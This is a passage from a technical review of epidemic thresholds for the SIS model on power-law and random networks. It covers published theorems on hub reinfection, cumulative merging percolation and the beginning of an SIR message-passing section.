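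To estimate how many there are, Boguñá first took all nodes with a degree above ln N and their direct neighbours. This group's share of the network shrinks as N grows. Boguñá then added the nodes on one shortest path between each pair of hubs, and the larger group's share grew with N and should level off at a finite value. Since hubs are joined by many paths, the actual group should be even larger.

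The reply also reported quasi-stationary simulations of the fraction infected at one time, for γ = 4 and a smallest degree of 2. If the comment were right, the inverse of this fraction would grow in proportion to (ln N)² for every λ below the heterogeneous mean-field threshold. It grew only for λ below the threshold predicted by the coarse-grained model. Between the two thresholds, it stayed constant as N increased, as expected if a finite fraction is infected.

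### How well the two arguments hold up

The path count is the weaker part of the reply. A node between two hubs is infected only occasionally, so there can be many such nodes with few infected at once. Below the threshold for ordinary spread, there are about κ times as many nodes at each further step from a hub, and each is infected with about λ times the probability. When λκ is below 1, the total number infected around a hub is therefore only a constant multiple of λk. At λ = 0.1 and κ = 5, it is about twice λk, which does not change how the comment's bound depends on N.

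The cutoff in the path count is also too low for networks of realistic size. In a network of a million nodes, ln N is about 14. By a rough calculation for γ = 4, a smallest degree of 3 and λ = 0.1, the comment's condition requires a degree of about 50 ln N, or nearly 700.

Mata and Ferreira showed that the doubts about the lifespan method were justified, using a network of two parts joined by a single link. Every node had 4 contacts in the large part and 6 in the small part. The small part had only as many nodes as the square root of the number in the large part, so its share of the network vanished as N grew. The small part could sustain infection from λ = 0.203 and the large part from 0.315. The lifespan peak approached 0.203. Above that value, the small part stays active for so long that the short outbreaks it sets off elsewhere eventually reach half of all nodes, even though few are infected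 at any one time.

They found something similar in a power-law network with γ = 3.5 and 30 million nodes. The seven largest hubs and their neighbours, about 13,200 nodes, began to sustain long-lasting infection at nearly the same λ as the whole network. The rest of the network, on its own, needed a higher λ, close to the heterogeneous mean-field value. At this size, a few hubs and their neighbours, less than a thousandth of the nodes, can therefore account for the lifespan threshold.

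Mata and Ferreira concluded that the lifespan threshold marks a localized epidemic and that a true epidemic probably has a finite threshold. Their main evidence was that the infected fraction fell as about N^(−0.8) at a fixed distance of 0.012 above the lifespan peak. But the peak moves to lower λ as N grows, so they measured larger networks at lower transmission rates. The infected fraction would then fall with N even if it did not depend on N at any fixed λ. The simulations in the reply kept λ fixed, so they are a better test of the disputed claim. Cota and colleagues' later runs also support the reply, because the infected fraction at λ = 0.088 levelled off at 100 million nodes.

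The comment's estimate has a flaw that the reply did not mention. It uses the average distance between hubs, which grows with N, but a hub only needs one comparable hub nearby. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2019), in *Cumulative Merging Percolation and the epidemic transition of the Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible model*, estimated the distance from a node of degree k to the nearest node with at least as many contacts as

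1 + (γ − 3)·ln(k/k_min)/ln κ,

where k_min is the smallest degree. This does not depend on N. At γ = 4 with a smallest degree of 3, a hub with 3,000 contacts has another at least as large about five links away, however big the network is. Nearby hubs also matter most at small λ. At λ = 0.1, each further link brings about five times as many hubs within reach but cuts the infection rate from each to one-eleventh.

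A hub above a certain degree, which depends on λ but not on N, stays infected long enough to infect the nearest hub of similar degree. Such hubs make up a fixed share of the network. This undermines the comment's conclusion that the infected fraction must vanish. Chatterjee and Durrett had already proved that this fraction stays positive for γ above 3, but neither side cited their theorem in the exchange.

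The fraction can still be extremely small. With a lifetime of exp(λ²k), the required degree at γ = 4 and λ = 0.1 is roughly 1,100. About one node in 50 million has that many contacts, and infection around these hubs would involve only a few nodes per million.

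## What has been proved about SIS on power-law random graphs

In 2009, three years before Lee and colleagues proposed a finite threshold, Chatterjee and Durrett had already proved that the SIS threshold goes to zero on power-law random graphs with γ above 3. Their proof and the later argument by Boguñá and colleagues both rely on distant hubs reinfecting one another, but the proof bounds the probability of each step, while the later argument uses estimates. Later theorems established how many nodes stay infected, how long the infection lasts, and for which degree distributions the threshold vanishes.

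### Networks that grow by preferential attachment

The first proof of this kind was for SIS on a different type of network, one that grows by preferential attachment. Berger, Borgs and colleagues (2005) proved in *On the Spread of Viruses on the Internet* that for every λ above zero, the probability that an infection becomes an epidemic does not shrink to zero as the network grows. This probability depends on where the infection starts. Averaged over all starting nodes, it is of the order of a fixed power of λ. From a typical node, it is about λ raised to the power ln(1/λ)/ln ln(1/λ), up to a constant factor in the exponent. This exponent grows as λ falls, so for small λ the average comes mainly from the few nodes close to a large hub.

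According to Chatterjee and Durrett, the result also covers networks in which each new link goes to a uniformly random node with probability q, and otherwise to a node chosen in proportion to its degree. The degree exponent is then 1 + 2/(1 − q), so q = 1/3 gives γ = 4. The proof shows that the infection survives for at least exp(cN^(1/(γ−1))) for some constant c. The largest degree is of order N^(1/(γ−1)), so this is roughly how long the largest hub could sustain the infection alone. This bound meets the looser standard for survival but not the stricter one.

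### The theorem of Chatterjee and Durrett

Chatterjee and Durrett worked with the configuration model, without double links or links from a node to itself. The share of nodes with degree k is close to Ck^(−γ) for large k, with γ above 3, and every node has at least three contacts. All nodes are infected at the start. Under these conditions, for every λ above zero there is a positive number p(λ), independent of N, with the following property. For any δ > 0 and any time t up to

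exp(N^(1−δ)),

the probability that at least a fraction p(λ) of all nodes is infected at time t tends to 1 as N grows.

The survival time is far longer than in the earlier result. With γ = 4 and a million nodes, N^(1/3) is 100, whereas N^0.9 is about 250,000. The theorem also concerns the fraction of nodes infected at one time, the quantity Lee and colleagues later asked for.

The minimum degree of 3 simplifies the proof. It makes the whole network connected with probability tending to 1, and it keeps the distance between any two nodes below about ln N/ln κ, where κ is again the average number of further contacts of a node reached along a link. Without it, the proof would have to treat the largest connected part of the network separately.

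The mean survival time of an infection also has an upper limit. *Exponential rate for the contact process extinction time* includes a short proof that on a connected network with N nodes and E links, it is at most exp(N + 2λE). The limit holds because, in each unit of time, the probability that every node recovers and no link transmits is at least exp(−N − 2λE). For a million nodes with an average degree of 10 and λ = 0.1, the limit is e^2,000,000. If the average degree stays finite as N grows, no one can therefore prove survival longer than exponential in N.

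### Keeping one star infected

Chatterjee and Durrett's proof begins with a lemma from Berger and colleagues. If only the hub of a star with k leaves is infected at first, the infection lasts a time of at least exp(λ²k/10) with probability tending to 1 as λ²k grows.

The proof applies this to a network by treating every node with degree at least N^ε as a star, where ε is a small positive number. There are about N^(1−ε(γ−1)) such nodes. A star of degree k is "hot" if at least λk/4 of its neighbours are infected and "lit" if at least λk/10 are. The gap between the two thresholds means a hot star can lose some infected neighbours and still be lit.

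Suppose that fewer than λk/4 leaves are infected. While the hub is infected, new leaves become infected at a total rate of at least 3λk/4, and infected leaves recover at a total rate of at most λk/4. The number of infected leaves therefore rises on average by at least λk/2 per unit of time. The hub recovers about once per unit of time, and an average of 1/λ leaves then recover before an infected leaf reinfects it. The gain exceeds the loss if λ²k > 2.

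When λ²k is much larger than 2, only a long run of bad luck can take a star from hot to below lit. Chatterjee and Durrett proved that for λ up to 1 and λ²k of at least 50, a hot star stays lit for a time of at least

exp(λ²k/80)/(λk),

except with probability at most 7·exp(−λ²k/80). In a network, the hub's contacts have other contacts too, but these can only add infection.

### Relighting stars that have gone out

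Even a large star eventually goes out, so the infection needs many stars that can relight one another. An infection crosses a path of m links within m units of time with a probability of at least

((1 − e^(−λ))/e²)^m.

Here, for the infection to cross a link, the first node must stay infected for one unit of time and transmit within that time, and the next node must still be infected at the end of it. Any two stars are at most about 2 ln N links apart, so the infection spreads from one to the other with probability at least N^(−b), where b depends on λ. At λ = 0.1, b is about 8.7.

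For a million nodes, this probability is below 10^(−52). But it falls only as a power of N, while the time a star stays lit grows exponentially with N^ε. In a large enough network, a hot star therefore has time for enough attempts that it almost certainly makes any other given star hot within time exp(N^(ε/2)). By a similar argument, a star that is lit but no longer hot almost certainly becomes hot again even sooner.

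Chatterjee and Durrett then counted the lit stars at intervals of 2·exp(N^(ε/2)). If some stars are out, the count rises by at least one in each interval, except with probability at most exp(−N^(ε/4)). They compared the count with a random walk that goes down by one with probability exp(−N^(ε/4)) and otherwise goes up by one. If the walk starts with seven-eighths of the stars lit, the probability that it falls to three-quarters before reaching the full number is exponentially small in the number of stars. The walk can therefore return to the full number about exp(N^(1−γε)) times before it falls that low, and setting ε = δ/γ gives the survival time in the theorem.

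### From lit stars to a fixed fraction of the network

The stars and their neighbours are a vanishing fraction of the network, so proving that many other nodes are infected requires another argument. This argument uses the duality of SIS, which means that if every node starts infected, the probability that node x is infected at time t equals the probability that an infection starting at x alone is still present somewhere at time t.

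In a complete record of all recoveries and attempted transmissions up to time t, node x is infected at time t if an unbroken chain of transmissions leads to it from some node at time zero. Reading the record backwards reverses the chain, so that it leads from x to that node. Each link transmits at the same rate in both directions, so the backward record is statistically the same as a forward one. The expected infected fraction at time t is therefore the average, over all starting nodes, of the probability that an infection started there survives to time t.

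Chatterjee and Durrett followed an infection that starts at a node with degree above (10/λ)^(2+δ). It stays around this node long enough to reach one with about 10/λ times the degree, where it stays even longer, and so on until it reaches a star. At λ = 0.1, the first node needs a degree above 10,000, and the degree grows about a hundredfold at each step. The probability of reaching a star does not shrink as N grows, and one lit star then lights at least three-quarters of the others. The required starting degree depends on λ but not on N, so nodes that meet it make up a fixed share of the network. The fates of infections from two randomly chosen nodes are almost independent, so the infected fraction is close to its average.

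### How many nodes stay infected

The same argument gives bounds on the infected fraction when λ is small. Chatterjee and Durrett showed that this fraction falls roughly as λ^β, with β between γ − 1 and 2γ − 3, or between 3 and 5 when γ = 4. They expected β to be 2γ − 3, because a hub needs a degree of about λ^(−2) to sustain infection and their upper bound on the infected fraction assumed a degree of only λ^(−1).

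Mountford, Valesin and Yao (2012) confirmed this in *Metastable Densities for the Contact Process on Power Law Random Graphs* and extended the result to every γ above 2. For small λ, the infected fraction is within constant factors of the following values.

| Degree exponent | Infected fraction | Degree a hub needs to pass infection to similar hubs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 < γ ≤ 5/2 | λ^(1/(3−γ)) | hubs need not sustain infection |
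| 5/2 < γ ≤ 3 | λ^(2γ−3)/(ln(1/λ))^(γ−2) | order of (1/λ²)·ln(1/λ) |
| γ > 3 | λ^(2γ−3)/(ln(1/λ))^(2γ−4) | order of (1/λ²)·(ln(1/λ))² |

For γ above 3, hubs with degrees near 1/λ² are typically about ln(1/λ) links apart. Each link multiplies the chance of transmission by about λ, so infection takes a time of order exp((ln(1/λ))²) to travel between them. Infection survives around a hub of degree k for a time exponential in λ²k, which exceeds the travel time only if k is at least of order (1/λ²)(ln(1/λ))². If all degrees in a part of the network are below 1/(8λ²), an infection there has a chance of less than (2λ)^d of ever reaching a given node d links away.

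The most likely way for an infection from a random node to survive is for that node to infect a neighbour that is one of these very large hubs. The share of links that lead to a node with degree above K is of order K^(−(γ−2)). Setting K to the required degree and multiplying by λ, to account for the chance of infecting the hub, gives the last row of the table. At γ = 4, the infected fraction is of order λ^5/(ln(1/λ))^4, so halving λ from 0.1 to 0.05 reduces it by a factor of about 90.

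For γ between 5/2 and 3, a large hub is usually linked directly to an even larger one. At γ = 3, the larger hub is usually two links away. Because the infection has only a short distance to travel, the required degree is lower.

For γ up to 5/2, hub reinfection is not important. Mountford and colleagues compared SIS with a process in which no node can be infected twice, and found that the two have survival probabilities of the same order on the infinite tree that the network resembles locally. The formula for Λ₁ also changes at γ = 5/2.

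Heterogeneous mean-field theory gives the right exponent only in the lowest range of γ. Huang and Durrett (2019) pointed out in *The Contact Process on Random Graphs and Galton-Watson Trees* that the theory predicts an infected fraction that scales as λ^(1/(3−γ)) up to γ = 3. At γ = 2.75, the mean-field exponent is 4 and the proven one is 2.5, so for small λ the theory greatly underestimates how many nodes stay infected. At γ = 3, the formula of Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2·e^(−1/(mλ)), falls faster than any power of λ as λ goes to zero, while the true fraction falls as λ³/ln(1/λ).

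### Survival for a time exponential in N

The survival time exp(N^(1−δ)) falls slightly short of the stricter standard. Mountford, Mourrat and colleagues (2012) met that standard in *Exponential extinction time of the contact process on finite graphs*, proving that for any λ above zero there is a constant c > 0 such that the infection survives for at least e^(cN) with probability tending to 1. They stated the result for all γ above 2 and gave the proof for γ above 3, the harder case because the network has fewer links and smaller hubs.

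Their proof uses hubs whose degree exceeds a fixed value M, which depends on λ but not on N. These hubs are a fixed share of all nodes, whereas the stars used by Chatterjee and Durrett are a shrinking share as N grows. Most of the hubs have other hubs within a limited distance. Mountford and colleagues arranged them in a tree in which each hub has only a few neighbours. They checked the infection at long, regular intervals, each time counting a hub as active if many of its contacts were infected. An active hub very probably stays active until the next check and activates its neighbours in the tree.

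On this longer time scale, the hubs behave like nodes in an SIS model with a much higher transmission rate. Choosing M large enough raises that rate above the critical value for SIS on an infinite line of nodes. Mountford and colleagues had already proved that above this value, infection on any large tree with bounded degrees survives for a time exponential in the number of nodes. Boguñá and colleagues' coarse-grained model uses the same idea, but here the comparison is rigorous.

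### Which degree distributions have a positive threshold

Huang and Durrett studied how far the result extends beyond power laws, using Galton–Watson trees, in which each node has a random number of children drawn from the same distribution. A large random graph looks like such a tree around a typical node. They proved that if the distribution is subexponential, meaning its tail falls more slowly than any exponential, an infection can keep returning to the root at any λ above zero.

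The reason is again a comparison between lifetime and travel time. Suppose that a share pₖ of nodes has k children and the average number of children is μ. There are about μ^r nodes at distance r from a hub, so the nearest node with k children is at a distance of about

r = ln(1/pₖ)/ln μ.

The travel time is exponential in r, and the lifetime around a hub is exponential in k. With a subexponential distribution, suitable choices of k make r/k arbitrarily small, and the lifetime is then longer than the travel time. If pₖ = 2^(−k), then μ = 2 and r is about k, so both times are exponential in k and which is longer depends on λ.

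Bhamidi, Nam and colleagues (2019), in *Survival and extinction of epidemics on random graphs with general degrees*, proved that this is the exact dividing line. Let D be the degree of a random node. The degree distribution has an exponential tail if the average of e^(cD) is finite for some c > 0. For random graphs with a finite average of D² and enough links to have a giant connected component, they showed that:

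- with an exponential tail, the survival time is at most about N for small enough λ and exponential in N for large enough λ,
- without one, the survival time is exponential in N for every λ above zero.

All power laws are in the second group. Boguñá and colleagues had reached the same condition with a coarse-grained argument, which required the largest degree to grow faster than ln N.

To prove extinction, Bhamidi and colleagues changed the process on a tree in two ways that can only prolong the infection. They added a permanently infected parent above the root, and they let the root recover only when none of its descendants was infected. While the root is infected, the branches below it evolve independently, so a bound for shallow trees leads to a bound for deeper ones. In this modified process, a tree whose root has D children takes a time of order exp(cλD) to become free of infection.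 If the distribution of D has an exponential tail, this time has a finite mean for small λ.

The proof of long survival uses a set of high-degree nodes called an embedded expander. Any group of these nodes, up to a certain size, has more than twice as many members of the set within a distance R. The infection can therefore spread from one group to a larger one before it dies out. If the degree distribution has no exponential tail, the set can be chosen so that R is very small compared with the degrees of its members, so the argument works at any λ.

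### How fast the threshold falls

A threshold that goes to zero need not fall as fast as 1/Λ₁. For power laws with γ above 3, Huang and Durrett proved that it does, up to factors that grow or shrink more slowly than any power of N. The threshold of a network with N nodes is

N^(−(1+o(1))/(2(γ−1))),

where o(1) stands for a term that goes to zero. At γ = 4 this is about N^(−1/6), as the eigenvalue theory predicts. The lower bound is 1/Λ₁ itself, and the upper bound comes from hubs slightly smaller than the largest, which are numerous enough to relight one another. For this result, Huang and Durrett used the looser standard for survival.

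They also improved the lemma on stars, because the constant in the exponent matters when λ goes to zero as N grows. Their lower bound on the lifetime has an exponent of about λ²k/2 for small λ, up from λ²k/80. Their paper on periodic trees gives the full value, λ²k.

The eigenvalue prediction is less successful for lighter tails. If the share of nodes with degree above k follows the subexponential form exp(−k^(1/b)), with b above 1, the largest degree grows as (ln N)^b, so 1/Λ₁ falls as (ln N)^(−b/2). Huang and Durrett proved long survival only for λ above about (ln N)^(−(b−1)/2), because at lower values the infection around the largest hub dies out before it can reach another hub. With b = 2 and a million nodes, the two expressions are 0.07 and 0.27, ignoring constants. Huang and Durrett believed that the higher value is the true threshold, but it is only a conjecture that infection dies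 out below it.

### Random graphs without hubs

The degree distributions of Erdős–Rényi graphs have even lighter tails. In a large graph with average degree d, the share of nodes with degree k is close to d^k·e^(−d)/k!, which falls faster than any exponential. Bhamidi and colleagues concluded that for every d above 1, the SIS threshold stays above zero as the graph grows.

The eigenvalue threshold does not. Krivelevich and Sudakov, in *The largest eigenvalue of sparse random graphs*, proved that Λ₁ is close to the larger of √k_max and the average degree. With a fixed average degree, k_max grows without limit, and Λ₁ eventually grows as

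√(ln N/ln ln N).

Thus 1/Λ₁ goes to zero while the true threshold does not. This disproves Castellano and Pastor-Satorras's 2010 claim that the SIS threshold vanishes whenever the largest degree grows without limit. Hubs in these graphs can sustain infection for a while, but they are too far apart for their size to keep reinfecting one another.

The difference would be hard to see in any real network. With an average degree of 5, √k_max exceeds 5 only if some node has more than 25 contacts, which requires a graph of several billion nodes. 1/Λ₁ falls to 0.1 only when the largest hub has about 100 contacts, and a graph of this kind would need roughly 10^90 nodes to have such a hub.

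The true threshold is known only approximately. Nam, Nguyen and Sly (2019), in *Critical value asymptotics for the contact process on random graphs*, showed that it approaches 1/d as d grows, and that the survival time is exponential in N when λ is above 1/(d − 1). For d = 5, this upper limit is 0.25, consistent with the value of about 0.2 in Boguñá and colleagues' simulations. Nam and colleagues conjectured that there is a single threshold, equal to the λ above which infection can survive on the corresponding infinite tree. The proofs so far do not rule out a range of λ in which the survival time is longer than any power of N but shorter than exponential.

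Below the threshold, infection can still last much longer than ln N. Nguyen and Sly (2022), in *Subcritical epidemics on random graphs*, proved that for small λ the survival time on an Erdős–Rényi graph lies between

N^(cλ²/(ln(1/λ))²) and N^(Cλ²·ln(1/λ)),

where c and C are positive constants. On random graphs in which all nodes have the same degree, it is only of order ln N. The largest hub alone would account for a survival time of about exp(c·ln N/ln ln N), which is more than ln N but less than any power of N. The longer time comes from rare chains of linked nodes that all have high degrees. On such a chain, SIS behaves as it does on a line above the critical rate, so the survival time is exponential in the length of the chain. The longest chains have a length of order ln N, which makes the survival time a power of N.

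Lee and colleagues proposed a similar picture for power-law networks, in which rare regions delay the end of an infection but cannot prevent it. That picture is correct for Erdős–Rényi graphs at small λ.

### What remains open for a single network

These theorems all describe the limit as N goes to infinity, and many of their constants are too weak for the results to be informative about networks of realistic size. At λ = 0.1, Chatterjee and Durrett's star lemma guarantees with 99 per cent probability that a hub stays lit only if the hub has at least about 52,000 contacts, and then only for about an eighth of a recovery time. With ε = 0.1, the time they allow for relighting a star exceeds N^8.7 only in networks of more than about 10^62 nodes. Nguyen and Sly's proof uses chains of nodes that, at the same λ, have more than 200 million contacts each. These numbers result from choices that simplify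 the proofs, and they do not mean that infection dies out in smaller networks.

The exponential-tail criterion cannot classify a single network either, because any finite list of degrees could come from a distribution with or without an exponential tail. A power law cut off at a fixed maximum degree, such as a limit on how many people anyone can know, has an exponential tail and therefore a positive threshold. But Nam and colleagues noted that on the corresponding trees, a high enough cutoff can make this threshold arbitrarily small without changing the average degree.

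The theorems on power-law graphs also assume that contacts are fixed, that all links have the same transmission rate, and that links join nodes at random given their degrees. If links form in some other way, the distances between hubs can change, and the argument that hubs reinfect one another depends on those distances.

*Extinction time for the contact process on general graphs* (Schapira and Valesin, 2015) proves that on any connected network, random or not, if λ is above the critical rate for an infinite line, the survival time grows faster than exp(N/(ln N)^a) for every a above 1. Huang and Durrett cite a bound of 2 for this critical rate. If λ is below 1/Λ₁, the infection dies out quickly on any network. On a network with large hubs, most of the disputed values of λ lie between these two limits, where the general theorems do not determine how long an infection lasts.

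## Why simulations and theorems seemed to disagree

By 2019, theorems had established that the SIS threshold vanishes on random graphs with γ above 3, and how fast it falls. Huang and Durrett's result implies that for very large networks the threshold falls as 1/√k_max, apart from factors that vary more slowly than any power of k_max. Quenched mean-field theory gives the same rate. But in Boguñá and colleagues' simulations, the threshold fell more slowly. The infected fraction also grew much faster with λ in simulations than the proven power of λ allows.

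Castellano and Pastor-Satorras attributed the mismatch to network size, arguing that one mechanism sustains the infection in networks small enough to simulate and another in the far larger networks to which the theorems apply. They based this argument on cumulative merging percolation, a procedure for working out which hubs can keep one another infected. Ménard and Singh (2015) introduced the procedure in *Percolation by cumulative merging and phase transition for the contact process* to study SIS on infinite networks with no limit on degree.

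### The range of a hub

When λ is small, infection takes a time of order λ^(−r) to travel r links from a hub. Around a hub with k contacts, it lasts for about exp(λ²k/a), where a is a constant. Setting the two times equal gives the distance the infection can cover before it dies out around the hub:

r = k/k_a, where k_a = (a/λ²) ln(1/λ).

The value of a is uncertain. Boguñá and colleagues' approximate formula for the lifetime gives a = 4, while the estimate exp(λ²k) gives a = 1. At λ = 0.1, k_a is therefore about 920 if a = 4 and about 230 if a = 1.

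If two hubs with k and k′ contacts are within each other's range, either one can restart the infection around the other. The infection ends only if it dies out around both at nearly the same time, so the two lifetimes multiply. Since each lifetime is exponential in the hub's degree, the infection lasts about as long as it would around a single hub with k + k′ contacts, and the pair's range is correspondingly longer. If only the larger hub can reach the smaller one, the smaller cannot restart the infection around the larger, so the infection lasts little longer than it would around the larger hub alone.

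### The merging procedure

Castellano and Pastor-Satorras applied this reasoning to whole networks.

1. Mark every node with at least k_a contacts. Each marked hub starts as a cluster of its own, with a mass equal to its degree.
2. Give each cluster a range equal to its mass divided by k_a.
3. Merge two clusters if the distance between their nearest members is no greater than the smaller of the two ranges. Add their masses.
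4. Repeat until no more clusters can merge.

Unmarked nodes never join a cluster, but paths through them count towards the distances. Ménard and Singh proved that the order of merging does not affect the result. Merging never shortens a range, so two clusters that can merge at one step can still merge later.

Suppose k_a is 100, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.14 if a = 1, and four hubs lie along a chain.

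| Hub | Contacts | Initial range | Links to the next hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 300 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 400 | 4 | 2 |
| D | 100 | 1 | – |

At first, only A and B can merge. They are two links apart, and their ranges are 2 and 3. Hub C has a range of 4 and can reach B, but B cannot reach C. Once A and B have merged, their cluster has a mass of 500 and a range of 5, so it can merge with C. The new cluster has a mass of 900 and a range of 9, which covers D, but D stays outside because it has a range of only 1 and is two links from C. The cluster will often infect D, but D cannot restart the infection in the cluster.

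If every range were 1, none of these hubs would merge. That case is Lee and colleagues' degree-ordered percolation, in which hubs merge only if they are in direct contact.

### Two ways to form a giant cluster

Castellano and Pastor-Satorras took a giant cluster, one containing a finite fraction of all nodes, as the sign of a persistent epidemic. As in degree-ordered percolation, direct contact between marked hubs is enough to form a giant cluster at any k_a if γ is below 3, but only up to a certain k_a if γ is above 3. Above that k_a, a giant cluster can still form in two ways.

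The first starts from marked hubs that are in direct contact. Two such hubs have a combined mass of at least 2k_a and therefore a range of at least 2, so they can merge with a similar pair two links away. The largest hubs start this process because they have several marked neighbours. A hub has one marked neighbour on average if its degree is

k_c = (k_a/k_min)^(γ−2).

At γ = 4, with a smallest degree of 3 and k_a = 100, this is about 1,100. In computations on networks of 1 million and 10 million nodes with γ = 3.5, practically every marked hub with a marked neighbour joined the giant cluster. Such hubs make up a share of the network proportional to k_a^(−2(γ−2)). But as k_a rises, the groups of adjacent hubs become smaller and farther apart, until a range of 2 is too short to connect them and this mechanism fails.

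The second involves hubs with no marked neighbours. The distance from a hub to the nearest other hub of at least the same degree grows only as the logarithm of its degree, while the hub's range grows in proportion to its degree, so above some degree k_x the range exceeds the distance. Hubs above this degree merge in pairs, and the pairs keep merging because their ranges are longer. Since k_x is larger than k_a by a factor of order ln k_a, the giant cluster's share of the network is proportional to (k_a ln k_a)^(−(γ−1)).

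At γ = 4, the two shares fall roughly as k_a^(−4) and (k_a ln k_a)^(−3). The second falls more slowly, so distant hubs eventually dominate, but the logarithm keeps their share small until k_a is large. With a smallest degree of 3, the formulas give equal shares when k_a is about 4,000. At that value, only hubs with more than about 26,000 contacts can merge at a distance, and a network needs several hundred billion nodes to contain a hub that large. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras found that the change requires far more than a billion nodes at every γ.

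This estimate may be too high. Cirigliano, Cimini and colleagues (2022), in *Cumulative Merging Percolation*, noted that the formula for adjacent hubs overestimates the size of their cluster, so merging between distant hubs could dominate in smaller networks. They also tested other rules for the range. When it grew as the fifth power of the mass, the change at γ = 4 was expected at about 10,000 nodes, and their simulations agreed with the prediction for distant hubs. When the range grew only as the logarithm of the mass, and more slowly than the distance between hubs, distant hubs did not merge. These results support the theory of merging, but nobody can simulate the change for a range proportional to the mass, the rule that describes SIS.

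### Two laws for the falling threshold

In a finite network, merging between adjacent hubs stops when even the largest hub has too few marked neighbours. This happens when k_c reaches k_max, at a k_a of k_min·k_max^(1/(γ−2)). Because k_a is roughly proportional to 1/λ², the threshold falls as

k_max^(−1/(2(γ−2))),

apart from logarithmic factors. In much larger networks, the limit comes when k_x reaches k_max, and the threshold falls as

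ln(k_max)/√k_max.

The first exponent is 1/3 at γ = 3.5 and 1/4 at γ = 4, compared with 1/2 in quenched mean-field theory. The difference is large over the network sizes that Boguñá and colleagues simulated.

| | γ = 3.5, from 10,000 to 100 million nodes | γ = 4, from 10,000 to 10 million nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the largest degree | 40-fold | 10-fold |
| Fall in the threshold, quenched mean-field theory | 6.3-fold | 3.2-fold |
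| Fall in the threshold, merging of adjacent hubs | 3.4-fold | 1.8-fold |

Castellano and Pastor-Satorras compared the first law with these simulations and found good agreement for both values of γ, whereas 1/√k_max clearly failed. They plotted the law for both a = 1 and a = 4. At γ = 3.5 and a million nodes, the two thresholds differ by a factor of about 1.7, so the comparison tests how fast the threshold falls better than it tests its value. They derived the law after the simulations had been published. They also could not check it directly on merging clusters, because almost no finite clusters remain to measure near the threshold.

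The two laws are hard to tell apart by rate alone. At γ = 3.5, ln(k_max)/√k_max falls 3.2-fold over the simulated sizes, almost as much as the first law. The difference is clearer in a rough calculation that keeps the logarithmic factors in both derivations. Between a million and 100 million nodes, the threshold should fall as about N^(−0.11) if adjacent hubs set it and N^(−0.15) if distant hubs do. Cota and colleagues had measured about N^(−0.09) in simulations at this γ, which favours adjacent hubs.

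### The earlier views on one scale of λ

For a network with γ above 3, three values divide the range of λ: the eigenvalue threshold 1/Λ₁, the merging threshold λ_c(N), and the heterogeneous mean-field threshold ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩. The table shows how each theory predicts the infected fraction will behave.

| Theory | Below 1/Λ₁ | From 1/Λ₁ to λ_c(N) | From λ_c(N) to ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩ | Above ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
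| Heterogeneous mean-field | fast decay | fast decay | fast decay | endemic |
| Quenched mean-field | fast decay | endemic | endemic | endemic |
| Localization and Griffiths phase | fast decay | slow decay | slow decay | endemic |
| Cumulative merging | fast decay | slow decay | endemic | endemic |

On this account, Goltsev et al. and Lee et al. were right that activity around separate hubs just above 1/Λ₁ is not an epidemic. But they were wrong to extend this conclusion up to the mean-field threshold, because distant hubs can reinfect one another at infection rates well below it. Quenched mean-field theory correctly predicts the infection rate at which the largest hub becomes active, but not the rate at which the epidemic starts.

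As N grows, both 1/Λ₁ and λ_c(N) fall towards zero, while ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩ stays finite. At a fixed λ, the infection should therefore decay quickly on small networks, decay slowly on larger ones, and become endemic on the largest. Cota and colleagues' runs at λ = 0.088 followed this order, but the results were averaged over many networks, so they do not establish slow decay within a single one. In 2020, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras still considered the slow-decay range of λ untested. It is hard to test because both of its limits fall as the network grows.

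The order of the three values also depends on network size. In small networks, Boguñá and colleagues measured thresholds above ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩, so there is no range of infection rates where hub reinfection sustains an epidemic that ordinary spread could not.

### From merging clusters to a proof about SIS

Ménard and Singh proved a link between merging and SIS, but only in one direction and for a longer range, one that grows as the mass to the power 5/2 or more. If no infinite cluster forms at that range among the nodes above some degree, the infection dies out at small enough λ. They used this to prove that the threshold is positive on random geometric graphs, which link randomly scattered points that lie close together. An infinite graph of this kind has nodes with arbitrarily many contacts, but they are too far apart to sustain one another's infections.

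Ménard and Singh left open whether their theorem holds when the range is proportional to the mass, as it is in the SIS argument. They also left open the converse, that an infinite cluster implies a threshold of zero. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras assumed on physical grounds that the giant cluster and the epidemic appear at the same λ.

Chatterjee and Durrett, and later authors, proved without this assumption that the threshold vanishes on power-law graphs. The law for networks of realistic size does depend on the assumption and is still only a scaling argument. The factor ln(k_max) in the asymptotic law also depends on it. Huang and Durrett's theorem establishes the square root but is too coarse to confirm or exclude a logarithm. It also uses the looser standard for survival, which does not require a giant cluster.

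The merging argument also works for the lighter, subexponential tails where the eigenvalue prediction fails. With these tails, adjacent hubs are too rare to matter, and the merging of distant hubs gives a threshold that falls as (ln N)^(−(b−1)/2), apart from a factor involving ln ln N. Huang and Durrett had conjectured this rate.

Merging explains the theorem for the infected fraction better than it explains the simulations. If distant hubs form the giant cluster and each infects about λk of its contacts, adding up these contacts gives the proven power of λ, including its logarithmic factor. In networks small enough to simulate, the hubs are close enough to infect many of the same nodes, so this sum does not apply. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras left open the correct exponent for these networks.

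## The SIR threshold: message passing and the non-backtracking matrix

For γ above 3, the SIS threshold falls to zero because hubs catch the infection again after they recover. In the SIR model, recovered hubs are immune. The SIR threshold is instead calculated from the non-backtracking matrix, which records how infection can move from one link to the next without going straight back. This calculation is exact on large random graphs and gives a positive threshold for γ above 3.

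### Why SIR infection does not go back

If node j infects node i in the SIR model, i cannot reinfect j, because j is either still infected or already immune. Every infected node after the first case can therefore infect at most k − 1 of its k contacts. Van Mieghem described SIR infection as following paths, which visit no node twice, and SIS infection as following walks, which can revisit nodes.

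The exact SIR equation for the probability ρᵢ that node i is infected is

dρᵢ/dt = −ρᵢ + λ Σⱼ aᵢⱼρⱼ − λ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ [P(i and j both infected) + P(i recovered, j infected)].

Dropping the last sum would give the threshold 1/Λ₁. As in SIS, this is only a lower bound, because the neighbour that infected j is always either still infected or recovered, so the sum is not negligible even when infection is rare.

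### Message passing on a tree

Karrer and Newman (2010), in *A message passing approach for general epidemic models*, solved SIR exactly on trees, which are networks without loops. They assigned each link two numbers, called messages, one for each direction. The message H(i←j; t) is the probability that j has not passed the infection to i by time t.

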